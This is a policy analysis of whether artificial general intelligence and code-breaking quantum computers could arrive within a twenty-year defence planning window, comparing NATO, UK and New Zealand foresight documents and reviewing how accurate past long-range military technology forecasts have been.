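# Could artificial general intelligence and practical quantum computers arrive within a twenty-year defence planning window?

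## Why do defence planners look twenty years ahead, and what would count as arrival?

In long-term defence planning, a government decides what armed forces it will want a decade or more from now, and what it has to start buying, building and teaching today to have them. Two technologies now make this unusually hard. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most paid work at least as well as people do. A quantum computer calculates using the physics of atoms and other very small things, and a big enough one could break much of the encryption that protects military and civilian messages. Nobody knows whether AGI or a quantum computer that big will exist by the end of 2046, which is as far ahead as many defence plans now have to reach. Experts disagree about the dates, partly because they weigh the evidence differently and partly because they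 use the same word for different events.

### Why twenty years

Stojkovic and Dahl (2007) conclude in *Methodology for long term defence planning*, a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, that no planning period is universally accepted, and they settle for ten years or more. They cite a NATO handbook that recommends 10 to 30 years, a US Quadrennial Defense Review (then the Pentagon's four-yearly strategy review) that looked 20 years ahead, and a Croatian plan that covered only 2006 to 2015. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that prepares the alliance's future forces, counts 7 to 19 years as the medium term, so on its scale the long term starts at twenty years.

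The reasons for planning far ahead are firmer than the choice of twenty years. The most obvious is that military equipment stays in service for decades. The Columbia class is the US Navy's new type of submarine for carrying nuclear missiles. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that construction of the first boat formally began in 2020, that it is due in 2031, and that the class should stay in service until late in the century. The first boat will therefore be about fifteen years old at the end of 2046, with most of its working life ahead, and its crews will have to hide from sensors that nobody has yet designed. A navy cannot count on fixing problems later, because even modest changes to an existing nuclear warhead typically take a decade. The F-35 fighter and the Sentinel, the missile that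 will replace America's land-based Minuteman III, have similarly long lives.

Developing senior officers takes nearly as long as developing submarines. Armed forces promote from within, so the officers who will command brigades and warships in 2046 are mostly cadets and lieutenants now, and their training reflects a guess about the wars they will fight. Budgets also require a long view. Parliaments vote money for a year or a few years at a time, but a new fleet of aircraft commits them to spending on crews, fuel, repairs and eventually a replacement, and planners have to look far ahead to see when those bills will fall due. The European Defence Agency's *An Initial Long-Term Vision for European Defence Capability and Capacity Needs*, published in 2006, said that everyday decisions materially affect the capabilities Europe will have twenty years later. The European forces of 2026 are in part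 the result of what planners chose in 2006.

In the defence planning process that Stojkovic and Dahl set out, planners take political guidance, assess the environment in which the forces will operate, work out the missions, and write a set of planning situations, meaning hypothetical cases in which the government might use its forces. From these they derive the capabilities they need, compare them with the ones they have, draw up options and choose. An assumption about AGI or code-breaking enters near the beginning, in the assessment of the environment, and affects every later step. In *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning*, the Australian researchers Abbass, Bender and colleagues (2009) worked on a narrower question of the same form: how many field vehicles would an army need in 2025? Their method starts from imagined futures, turns each one into a list of transport tasks, and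 then counts the vehicles needed. If the imagined futures left out a technology, the count would be wrong even if the arithmetic were right.

An old objection to long-term planning is that it is wasted effort. Stojkovic and Dahl acknowledge research indicating that organisations never carry out many of their long-term plans, and that other plans become useless when the world changes quickly. They reply that the people responsible for carrying out the plans may be at fault. This may explain why some plans are never carried out, but it hardly addresses those that rapid change makes useless.

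Generous and colleagues argue that defence planning has relied on states developing their defences at about the same pace as science gives their adversaries new options. They expect AI to upset that balance. Their evidence is a set of forecasts that an analyst might have made in 2010 or 2015. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the hardest proteins in a recurring contest to predict protein structures rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, the accuracy that AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, has since achieved would not have been reached until the 2070s. FourCastNet, a weather model that uses neural networks, ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation, a gain that they say faster hardware alone would not have delivered until 2045.

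These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. The three writers picked them in hindsight from among AI's best-known successes, and any breakthrough will prove a straight-line forecast from old results wrong. The comparisons show that a careful analyst can be wrong by half a century about one field, but not how often that happens or whether it carries over to something like finding submarines. Still, one such surprise would be enough to cause trouble for a planner whose boats must stay hidden until late in the century.

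### What the term AGI covers

AGI has no agreed test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study by the American research organisation RAND, uses the term mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. This is the most practical definition for a planner because it concerns observable work, and AGI has this meaning here unless otherwise stated. Sarma and colleagues admit that the definition leaves open which tasks qualify and how much "most" is. This gap is wide for armed forces, because a system might handle intelligence reports, contracts, software and staff work superbly and still be unable to change the track on a tank.

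High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a stricter idea. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses the term for the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system with a few stubborn weaknesses would not qualify, nor would one that works but costs more than human workers. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much weaker requirement. Sarma and colleagues use both wordings. Anyone comparing two HLMI dates has to check which wording the respondents saw.

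A third definition comes from legislation. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025) in the U.S. Senate, a bill that would require the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee on AGI, similar to the Pentagon's current AI Futures Steering Committee. The bill defines AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as opposed to narrow systems for specific jobs. It sets no criteria for work, money, cost or physical ability. The word "potential" makes this definition hard to apply. An enthusiast could argue that the leading models of 2026 already meet it, a sceptic could answer that nobody has a way to measure potential, and the text of the bill would not settle the disagreement.

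Survey forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, and Sarma and colleagues report two of the medians. The researchers gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047, a year after the planning window ends. For "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation, the date was 2116, probably after the last Columbia-class boat has been scrapped. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date partly by the time that economic deployment takes. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people ought to be most of the way to doing every occupation. It is hard to believe that the remaining step takes 69 years. The gap is probably due in good part to how people answer survey questions. Sarma and colleagues also report that different framings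 of a single milestone can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years.

Other definitions describe events that may matter more to a defence ministry than AGI. One concerns AI that can automate nearly all AI research, which could make later progress much faster. Another compares machines with the best human professionals instead of typical ones. To score progress towards AGI, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divided human cognition into ten areas and adapted psychological tests to each. In October 2025 they put GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5, then a recent model, at 57%. Those figures are already dated, but the low marks for long-term memory show how uneven a capable system can be. Planners should also take seriously Sarma and colleagues' point that dangerous abilities in hacking, biology or persuasion may come before AGI on any of these definitions. In wargames that RAND ran in 2024, participants'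 advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

### The "Super Intelligence" label

A recent change in official American terminology could mislead readers. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Section 3 of the order, which the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full, gives the new name the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. That law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, so a program that suggests a driving route would qualify.

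Outside government, developers typically use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, and so something past AGI, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. A federal strategy or budget line that mentions Super Intelligence is therefore not evidence that anyone has crossed a threshold. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order does not alter any statute, though the president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact. Both terms remain in use, and Giella found a State Department page that describes a project as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times further down.

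### What a quantum computer would and would not do

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a blend of the two. The blend is described by two numbers called amplitudes, α and β, where |α|² is the chance of reading a 0, |β|² is the chance of reading a 1, and the two chances add up to one. Describing *n* qubits together takes 2ⁿ amplitudes. For 300 qubits, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is why ordinary computers struggle to simulate even small quantum systems.

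Reading a quantum computer's qubits yields a single string of 0s and 1s and destroys the rest, so a machine that merely held every possible answer would return one at random. The common idea that a quantum computer tries every answer at once is therefore misleading. Quantum computers are useful because amplitudes, unlike ordinary probabilities, can be negative, so two routes to the same wrong answer can cancel each other out. A quantum algorithm makes wrong answers cancel and right ones reinforce. Mathematicians know such algorithms for rather few kinds of problem.

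The most natural use of a quantum computer is simulating molecules and materials. Because these obey quantum physics, the machine can in principle track how electrons behave in a catalyst, a battery or a new alloy, where an ordinary computer has to approximate. The use that worries defence ministries goes back to 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast quantum method for splitting a large number into its prime factors and for a related problem, the discrete logarithm. Much of the public-key encryption in wide use depends on these problems being hard. Public-key encryption lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret over an open line, and the same mathematics supports the digital signatures that authenticate a software update or an order. An ordinary computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, but recovering them from a 617-digit product, a common size, is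 beyond any practical effort with the best public methods. Shor's method would make it feasible on a large and reliable enough quantum computer.

Most other gains are modest. Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer can search through *N* possibilities in about √N steps. Against a 128-bit secret key, this cuts the work from around 2¹²⁸ guesses to around 2⁶⁴ steps, which the machine has to perform largely one after another. Doubling the length of the key restores the old margin, so the ciphers that encrypt bulk data, which use a single shared key, are in far less danger than public-key encryption. The everyday work of a headquarters computer, such as moving records, drawing maps or sending messages, would gain nothing, so a quantum computer is best thought of as a specialised instrument. Quantum sensors, which measure gravity, time or magnetic fields very precisely, and quantum communication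 links are separate technologies with their own timetables, and progress in one is weak evidence of progress in the others.

"Useful quantum computer" can refer to several kinds of machine, and this report distinguishes three. A scientifically useful machine answers a question that researchers care about and could not practically answer otherwise. Its cost hardly matters, and one good result in chemistry would be enough. "Utility-scale quantum computer" is the term used by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, for a machine whose computational value exceeds its cost. A cryptographically relevant quantum computer can break the public-key encryption in wide use today.

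It is safe to assume only part of the order in which quantum computers would reach these milestones. A machine may well be useful to science long before it is profitable. It is less clear whether a machine would be profitable before it could break codes, because an intelligence service might value reading a rival's messages enough to run a machine that no company would buy. The threat also depends on how fast the machine breaks codes. One that needed a month for each key would seriously threaten a stored archive but be of little use against a radio network that changes its keys every day. Reaching any of these milestones depends on how many reliable qubits engineers can build out of unreliable ones.

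### What would count as arrival

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of AGI into three stages. The first, capability existence, is when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that made it. The second, operational deployment, is when people have built the ability into widely used products or routines. The third, the onset of societal transformation, is when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become measurable. These stages also fit quantum computers reasonably well.

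| Stage | AGI | Quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | One developer has a system that does most economically valuable work at human level | One laboratory, company or state has a machine that passes a named threshold |
| Deployment | Companies, ministries and armed forces rely on it in daily work | Customers pay for time on a utility-scale machine, or an intelligence service decrypts messages as a routine |
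| Transformation | Output, employment or the military balance shifts measurably | Industries come to depend on its results, or states can no longer trust messages and signatures under the old encryption |

Arrival means capability, so a technology has arrived once a working system exists in at least one place, whether or not its owner has announced it. Fielding, the military form of deployment, means that armed forces use the technology regularly. Without this distinction, two forecasters can appear to disagree when both are right. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045.

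A new capability can take a long time to have an effect. When American factories adopted electric power, productivity gains across whole industries came two to four decades after the first adoption, a delay at least as long as the planning window. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But armed forces do not adopt technology the way the public does. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the United States had little ability to use the most powerful models for a broad range of highly consequential defence needs, and they mostly blamed missing computing infrastructure and slow procurement. AGI could therefore arrive well inside the window and still be missing from most units at the end of it. An adversary with fewer rules might adopt it sooner, so planners cannot assume that a delay in their own ministry will be matched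 elsewhere.

One quantum computer in one building could do harm by breaking codes, without thousands of machines in the hands of troops. The step from capability to deployment might therefore take only as long as decrypting the first message. Some of the harm comes before arrival, because an adversary records encrypted traffic today and keeps it until a quantum computer can read it, a practice known as harvest now, decrypt later. A secret that must hold until 2060 is therefore at risk from a machine that first runs in 2050, four years after the window closes. AGI has no close equivalent, since nobody can store today's work for a future system to undo in the same way.

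Quantum computers and AGI also differ in how anyone would know they had arrived. The owner of a code-breaking quantum computer could prove it existed by publishing the factors of a large number, which anyone with a laptop could check by multiplication, but a state would have every reason to keep it secret. AGI could also be kept secret, and it would be harder to prove even if its developer wanted to. Sarma and colleagues doubt that controlled tests can definitively establish broad, real-world ability, because benchmarks measure narrow tasks. A developer might therefore announce AGI in good faith and leave defence ministries arguing for years about whether it had arrived.

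## What do defence organisations now assume about the two technologies?

Governments and alliances publish foresight documents that describe the world their forces may have to operate in. Planners draw on them early, at the step in Stojkovic and Dahl's process where assumptions about technology enter a plan. Three recent examples are NATO's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026) and the New Zealand Ministry of Defence's *Long-term Insights Briefing* (2026). They differ widely on AGI. NATO mentions it once, as something that might happen, the British ministry writes as though it will exist by 2040, and New Zealand's leaves it out. All three expect quantum computing to matter, but only NATO gives a year, and the evidence for that year is thin.

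### The three documents

The report by NATO's research arm, the Science and Technology Organization, is a twenty-year outlook that ends one year before the planning window does. Staff surveyed NATO's network of experts, read national strategies and think-tank reports (partly with AI tools) and held two workshops in 2024. They sorted the results into six broad trends, one of which is a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology.

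The British document, from March 2026, goes only as far as 2040. It builds on an earlier British study, *Global Strategic Trends: Out to 2055*, which described five future worlds with different alliances, technologies and societies. The UK Ministry of Defence looked for features of military operations that recur across those worlds. A feature that appears in all of them is a "good bet", which force designers can address directly, and one that appears in many is a "probable bet". A third group covers unlikely events with far-reaching consequences, for which the ministry advises forces to make a contingency plan or consciously accept the risk of not having one.

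New Zealand law requires the Ministry of Defence to publish a briefing on long-term trends every three years. The latest, published on 10 February 2026, covers military capabilities "beyond 2035", with no end year. To prepare it, the New Zealand Ministry of Defence (2026) took a list of emerging technologies from the European Defence Agency and rated each for its likely effect and its readiness, with readiness on a scale from basic research to equipment proven in use. Interviews with experts supplemented the ratings.

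Each of the three carries a notice that it is not official policy. NATO also has a classified second volume with recommendations for its leaders, and New Zealand's researchers list restricted access to classified work among the limits of their study. A technology missing from a public text may therefore appear in a secret one. The public texts still matter because allies, parliaments and arms manufacturers read them, and because the British ministry wants force designers to test their assumptions against the ministry's.

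| Document | Looks ahead to | AGI | Quantum computing | Date, probability or scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, 2025 | 2045 | One conditional sentence, without a definition | Reliable capacity by 2029; no discussion of code-breaking | One date, from a magazine article; no probability |
| UK Ministry of Defence, March 2026 | 2040 | Not listed as an event, but taken for granted in an entry on superintelligence | Likely to make many encryption methods obsolete | No date within the period; likelihood in words only |
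| New Zealand Ministry of Defence, February 2026 | Beyond 2035, no end year | Silent | A future threat to military encryption, from a science still "largely theoretical" | No date or probability; short imagined scenarios |

### AGI: an "if", a premise and a silence

NATO expects generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, to change how scientists do research, and adds that "If Artificial General Intelligence is developed, its effects will be even more revolutionary." The report contains nothing else on AGI and gives no definition, date or source. Elsewhere, NATO expects synthetic biology, the re-engineering of living organisms, to drive the next revolutionary cycle in technology. That is hard to reconcile with a serious expectation of AGI before 2045, because a machine that could do most skilled work would presumably transform biology and other fields too.

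The UK Ministry of Defence goes much further, though perhaps without meaning to. It calls a step from AGI to "artificial super intelligence" feasible by 2040. Its list of unlikely but serious events includes "Artificial super intelligence replaces artificial general intelligence and is differentially adopted", meaning that some states or groups would have it and others would not. AGI would have to exist before superintelligence could replace it, yet the ministry does not define AGI, estimate when it will arrive or include it on any of its lists of bets.

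Taken literally, this means that British force designers should assume machines able to do most economically valuable work within fourteen years. The rest of the document does not describe such a world. Its account of economic change covers supply chains, energy and globalisation, and mentions automation only in passing. It expects cities to adopt new technology partly because their workforces are shrinking and ageing. It also expects military staff in 2040 to still need "new cognitive skills" to avoid being overwhelmed by data. Most likely, the ministry used "artificial general intelligence" loosely, for the very capable AI that it expects by then.

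The loose wording of the ministry's scheme leaves designers with advice about superintelligence, which is to prepare a contingency plan or accept the risk, but none about AGI, the earlier and presumably more likely event. American readers could also mistake the British entry for a remark about software already in use, because US agencies have had to write "Super Intelligence" for ordinary AI since September 2026.

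The ministry is more careful about human control. It expects people to loosen their supervision if AI "verifiably outperforms humans". Today a person typically approves each important decision, which is known as having a human in the loop. Later a person might only watch and step in when necessary, and later still only start the process. In some circumstances nobody would be involved. Superior performance may be hard to verify, since Sarma and colleagues doubt that controlled tests can establish broad ability in the real world. A ministry that waited for proof might wait for years while a less cautious rival went ahead.

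New Zealand's Ministry of Defence does not mention AGI in its briefing. The briefing describes AI that translates intercepted speech, picks out suspicious ships, proposes targets and predicts when a unit will run out of fuel. It calls teamwork between people and machines the most uncertain of its four themes. AGI may be missing because the briefing's method begins with a list of recognised technologies. Engineers can rate the readiness of a laser weapon or a fuel cell by testing a prototype, but they would struggle to rate AGI, which has no agreed test or list of parts. Starting from such a list is a reasonable way to decide what to buy next, though it will tend to miss anything that does not yet exist as a separate item of equipment.

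### The assumption that skilled people stay scarce

A plan can assume something about AGI without mentioning it. The clearest examples in all three documents concern people.

NATO sees recruiting, training and retaining talent as a key part of the competition over AI and quantum technology. It compares at length how many leading researchers the United States and China educate and employ. It also expects automated manufacturing to displace many low-skilled workers and increase demand for highly skilled ones. This emphasis on skilled people is sensible if AI remains a tool for experts. If AI could do nearly all AI research, the number of doctorates a country awards would matter less, and its supply of chips and electricity would matter more.

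The British ministry lists it as a good bet that people and AI together will outperform either alone. Good bets have to appear in every one of its futures, so this formally rules out any future in which a machine does better without human help. However, the same document allows for that future in its passage on supervision. New Zealand's ministry expects machines to take over the tasks they do better, so that personnel can concentrate on the duties that "only they can or should perform". With AGI, there would be few duties that only people can perform, so the case for reserving duties for people would rest mostly on whether only people should perform them. The ministry also wants future personnel to be skilled in strategic reasoning, and it warns that armed forces may struggle to find enough staff with technical training.

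These workforce assumptions may still turn out to be right for much of the planning window. Armed forces adopt technology slowly, as the American experience described by Generous and colleagues suggests, so a navy could be short of technicians in 2040 even if a company had built AGI in 2035. The law also gives people a role even where machines could do the work better. The New Zealand Ministry of Defence insists that someone must remain accountable for the use of force, and that designers should build this accountability into a system from the start. But neither ministry argues that slow adoption will keep people scarce, and neither appears to have considered that people might stop being scarce.

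This affects decisions about recruitment and training, whose benefits take decades to appear. An officer who starts in 2027 and serves for thirty years will retire in 2057. If all three organisations have assumed, without stating it, that expert judgement will remain scarce, nobody reviewing their plans will know to check that assumption.

### Quantum computing: the weak footing of a firm date

NATO reports that experts expect "reliable quantum computing capacity" to be available by 2029. This is the only date the three documents give for either technology's arrival, and it rests on a September 2024 article in the magazine *New Scientist*. NATO also gives a projection that quantum technologies will be worth trillions of dollars by 2035, but the source cited is a McKinsey survey about companies' use of AI. NATO says that quantum computing is much less mature than AI and expects it to need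 several years before it is "fully realised".

The date is also weak because NATO does not define "reliable". A machine with a few dozen dependable logical qubits might qualify and be useful to a few physicists, but breaking public-key encryption would take a far larger one. If a laboratory announces reliable quantum computing in 2029, NATO's forecast will look correct, but planners will have learned little about the risk to encrypted messages. DARPA's evaluators, by contrast, work towards a stated threshold, the utility-scale quantum computer.

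NATO's public volume does not warn that an adversary might one day use a quantum computer to read the alliance's encrypted traffic, the danger that makes the technology urgent for most defence ministries. It mentions advances in cryptography as one application of quantum computing, alongside drug delivery and environmental monitoring. Post-quantum cryptography appears only as a category in a count of where top researchers work. The classified volume may cover the danger, but a national official who had only the public one would not learn of it.

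The UK Ministry of Defence counts it as a good bet that quantum computing "will likely render many encryption algorithms in use obsolete". It lists the use of quantum decryption to intercept communications in real time as a probable bet, though this is much more demanding because the machine would have to break each key almost immediately. Elsewhere the ministry is more cautious, and says only that quantum technology could "potentially" make current encryption obsolete.

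The label "good bet" means that a feature recurs across the ministry's five imagined worlds, so the forecast does not depend on, say, whether alliances hold together or global rules collapse. It is not a probability. Whether engineers can build a large quantum computer by 2040 depends on physics, money and manufacturing, and if all five worlds assume success, their agreement adds no evidence that it will happen. The ministry does not attach percentages to "likely" or "feasible" either.

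It also states that military forces will probably move to quantum-resistant encryption "in response" to quantum computing. If that means they will switch only once practical quantum computers exist, it ignores "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, because switching then would protect only messages sent afterwards.

In the introduction to its briefing, the New Zealand Ministry of Defence uses quantum science as its example of research that is "largely theoretical with uncertain timelines". In later chapters, it says that adversaries will "almost certainly" use quantum computing to attack and to defend, and gives the breaking of military encryption as an example of what future weapons may do. These statements are consistent if the ministry is confident about what the technology would be used for but unsure when it will work. Without relying on a date, it argues that investment in post-quantum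 cryptography should be an integral part of developing any new capability, because each new digital system gives an attacker more to aim at.

This is the most useful statement about quantum computing in the three documents for someone deciding what to do next year, even though New Zealand has made the least effort to predict when the machines will arrive.

The documents also differ about remedies. All three discuss quantum key distribution, a way of sharing secret keys by sending quantum particles, which an eavesdropper would detectably disturb. NATO expects it to provide "fully secure lines of communication" in the longer term, and New Zealand calls the result extremely secure. The British ministry says the need for reliable quantum memory and repeaters, devices that would carry the signal over long distances, is still a significant technical barrier. Quantum key distribution is different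 from post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and needs no special link. A reader of NATO's volume could easily conclude that the way to defend against quantum computers is with more quantum hardware.

NATO says that quantum sensors could detect submarines, underground structures and nuclear weapons, and that research on quantum sensing, navigation and communication is further ahead than research on quantum computing. The British ministry says quantum radar could vastly improve the detection of stealth aircraft. A navy whose submarines must stay hidden until late in the century may have more to fear from quantum sensors than from quantum code-breaking, and the 2029 date for computing does not indicate when such sensors might arrive.

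### Is quantum the dated technology and AGI the speculative one?

Of the three organisations, only NATO treats quantum computing as an engineering project with a delivery date and AGI as speculation. Its report gives 2029 for quantum computing and discusses AGI with an "if". The British ministry dates neither technology more closely than its 2040 horizon. If anything, it takes AGI more for granted, since quantum code-breaking at least appears on its lists. New Zealand's ministry uses quantum science as its example of uncertainty and does not discuss AGI.

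In the British and New Zealand texts, the clearer contrast is in what officials can do about each technology. Quantum computers would break a certain kind of encryption, but forces can replace it, so an official can set up a project with a budget. AGI has no single harm, and so no obvious item to buy. The British ministry's advice on AI consists mostly of questions about trust, error and escalation, such as what happens when one side uses AI to deceive the other side's AI. These are good questions, but they are hard to turn into a purchase. The documents may say more about quantum computing because there is more to do about it, which has no bearing on which technology will come first.

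NATO's survey asked experts to rate each of the six trends for its impact on the alliance, from 0 to 10, and to say when between 2025 and 2045 it would reach full maturity. AI and quantum technology formed a single trend, so the experts gave one rating and one date for both, although NATO itself describes them as very different areas of science at different stages of development. Planners therefore cannot use the average date to decide which of the two to prepare for first.

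The three documents are not fully independent of one another. NATO thanks Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the Norwegian and Swedish defence research establishments for their help. The UK Ministry of Defence thanks the same British laboratory, the same Swedish agency and NATO's own foresight staff, along with officials from Australia, Japan, Germany and elsewhere. New Zealand's bibliography includes two British defence publications and two from the European Defence Agency. Britain and New Zealand agree that quantum computers will threaten encryption, but they may be partly repeating a view that circulates among allied staffs. The mathematics behind that view is sound, but their agreement adds little to the evidence on timing.

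Their disagreement about AGI is more informative because these organisations read each other's work and consult many of the same people. One treats AGI as a premise, one mentions it only conditionally, and one does not mention it, which suggests that allied staffs had no common view on it.

### How quickly the documents age

Publication dates are a poor guide to whether a document is out of date. NATO's report came out in 2025, but much of its evidence on AI and quantum computing is from 2024, including the workshops and the *New Scientist* article. To illustrate new military uses of AI, it cites a US Army smartphone application that identifies equipment in combat areas. Its statement that AGI would be revolutionary if somebody developed it is still true, but has aged badly as guidance for planners because it gives them nothing to act on.

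The New Zealand and British documents are a better test of whether timing explains the differences, because they appeared at most about seven weeks apart. AGI is taken for granted in the British document and missing from New Zealand's. The New Zealand Ministry of Defence's *Consultation on the Ministry of Defence's Draft Long-term Insights Briefing* (2025) ran for three weeks that November, late in the drafting, and the draft already contained the example of quantum code-breaking that is in the final version. The ministry received fourteen submissions, half of them from businesses, and made only minor amendments. Its summary of the responses does not mention AGI. In the earlier round, on the choice of topic, respondents had named quantum computing among the most influential technologies. The difference between the two ministries therefore owes more to method and habit than to when each wrote.

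These reports also go out of date between editions. NATO published the previous version of its report in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and took about two years to replace it. New Zealand's next briefing is due around the start of 2029. By then the date NATO gives for reliable quantum computing will have arrived, and AI will have passed through several more generations. A three-year cycle works well for trends such as an ageing population or a warming ocean, but with AI, planners will spend much of each cycle relying on a description of systems that have already been replaced.

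All three organisations worry about depending on private companies for critical technology, and NATO and New Zealand also warn that new systems are hard to combine with old ones. These warnings stay relevant longer than the rest of the content because they do not depend on which AI model is currently best. Passages that describe current AI or name a year go out of date fastest, and planners are most likely to copy those passages into slides.

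### The American committee on AGI

Section 1535 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets policy for the Pentagon, created an AI Futures Steering Committee to examine possible paths to AGI. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and none of the three foresight documents could have drawn on any conclusions the committee has reached.

The committee has to answer for its work, because it has a named subject and a deadline, and members of Congress can ask why a question went unanswered. NATO's experts can leave AGI at one sentence because nobody asked them for more. The committee could still meet its deadline with a text as vague as the British one. It must report to Congress but need not publish its report, and an assessment of rivals' progress towards AGI would be an obvious candidate for classification.

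The report will be more useful if it defines artificial general intelligence by the work a system can do and gives separate dates for capability and fielding. Such a definition would at least let officials disagree about evidence. Wording like that of Senator Rounds's bill, which refers to the "potential" to match human intelligence, would not settle whether a system qualifies. Separate dates would help because capability and fielding call for different preparations.

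## How accurate have twenty-year technology forecasts been?

Only a few researchers have checked old long-range forecasts against what happened, and the success rates they found range from 14% to 76%. Most of the difference comes from what each team counted as a success.

### What the 1990s expected of 2020

The study of forecast accuracy closest to a defence planner's problem is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti, both senior officials at the US Army Research Laboratory, searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described the military technology of 2020 in enough detail to verify. They found five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, the findings of an Army project called the Army After Next, a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, and a 1991 adventure novel by Ralph Peters,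 then an Army intelligence officer. From these they took 81 statements, for example that robotic vehicles would act as scouts and that front-line troops would use palm-sized drones. They excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval or air systems, and anything too vague to assess or too secret to check in public sources.

A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, the system had been proved in tests, offered for sale or used experimentally in any technologically developed country. Kott and Perconti did not require widespread military adoption, because that often does not happen until there is a war. Ten senior civilian scientists employed by the US Army scored the statements in their own fields from 0 to 1. At least four of them scored each statement, giving 637 scores in total. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti generally took the prevailing score and gave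 more weight to those who knew the field best.

The 81 statements averaged 0.76, and 66 of them (81%) scored at least half. By a looser standard, which required only that the forecast point to a line of research that had advanced and still attracted funding, 72 statements (89%) passed. Forecasts about information (sensing, cyber warfare and command) averaged 0.87, while those about physical things (weapons, protection and vehicles) averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons that strike targets in direct view, several of which concerned lasers and electromagnetic guns, averaged only 0.50.

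These figures are less reassuring than they look, partly because some of the statements were easy to get right. One was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield, which few people in the late 1990s would have disputed. The list also includes opposing forecasts on some subjects. Peters expected an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship and O'Hanlon expected no such guns on any ground or air platform, so one of them was very likely to be right whatever happened.

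Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, changing "It is possible, if research succeeds" to "will be available". This penalises cautious forecasters and makes it impossible to tell whether developments they thought likely happened more often than those they thought merely possible. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for a grant-making foundation, found the same weaknesses throughout this kind of research. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and researchers seldom had a simple baseline, such as a straight-line projection, to compare the forecasts with. Many old forecasts were also too vague to mark. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable".

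The biggest gap in Kott and Perconti's study, as they acknowledge, is that they marked only the predictions forecasters made, not the developments they missed. In 1992 outside experts completed STAR 21, a study of technologies for the Army of the twenty-first century. According to Lyons, Chait and Valdes (2009), in *Forecasting Science and Technology for the Department of Defense*, about a quarter of its predictions were right on target after 15 years. The experts expected too much of electromagnetic guns and too little of computer memory. They also did not anticipate the impact of the internet or the spread of wireless devices, omissions that a marking scheme like Kott and Perconti's would not have penalised.

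### How 14% and 76% can both be right

Kott and Perconti compare their result with a much less encouraging one. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied technology in general and found that about 38% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more ahead.

Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 therefore succeeded if the event fell between 2014 and 2026. If that forecast was for a new kind of drone, and the drone appeared in 2005, Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as a failure because the drone came nine years before the window opened. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks because the drone existed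 by 2020. Their rule never penalises a forecast for predicting an event too late, and that alone could account for much of the gap.

The two teams may also have used different tests of success. Kott and Perconti say that Fye and colleagues judged whether a technology had reached a predicted level of adoption, whereas their own study required only a working system. The two studies cover slightly different time horizons as well. Fye and colleagues had so few forecasts longer than twenty years that they removed them as outliers, so their 14% figure describes horizons of roughly 11 to 20 years.

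Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while methods that extend measured trends were best at predicting when. This fits the gap, because a list of things that will exist by 2020 mostly tests whether experts can predict what will happen, rather than exactly when. A planner can therefore give more credence to a good panel's list of what will exist by 2046 than to the year it gives for each item.

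These findings do not make it possible to identify good forecasts in advance. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a related study for the Pentagon, in which analysts verified 1,055 forecasts. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess, though Muehlhauser does not find the random guesses used in this line of work a convincing standard. The analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

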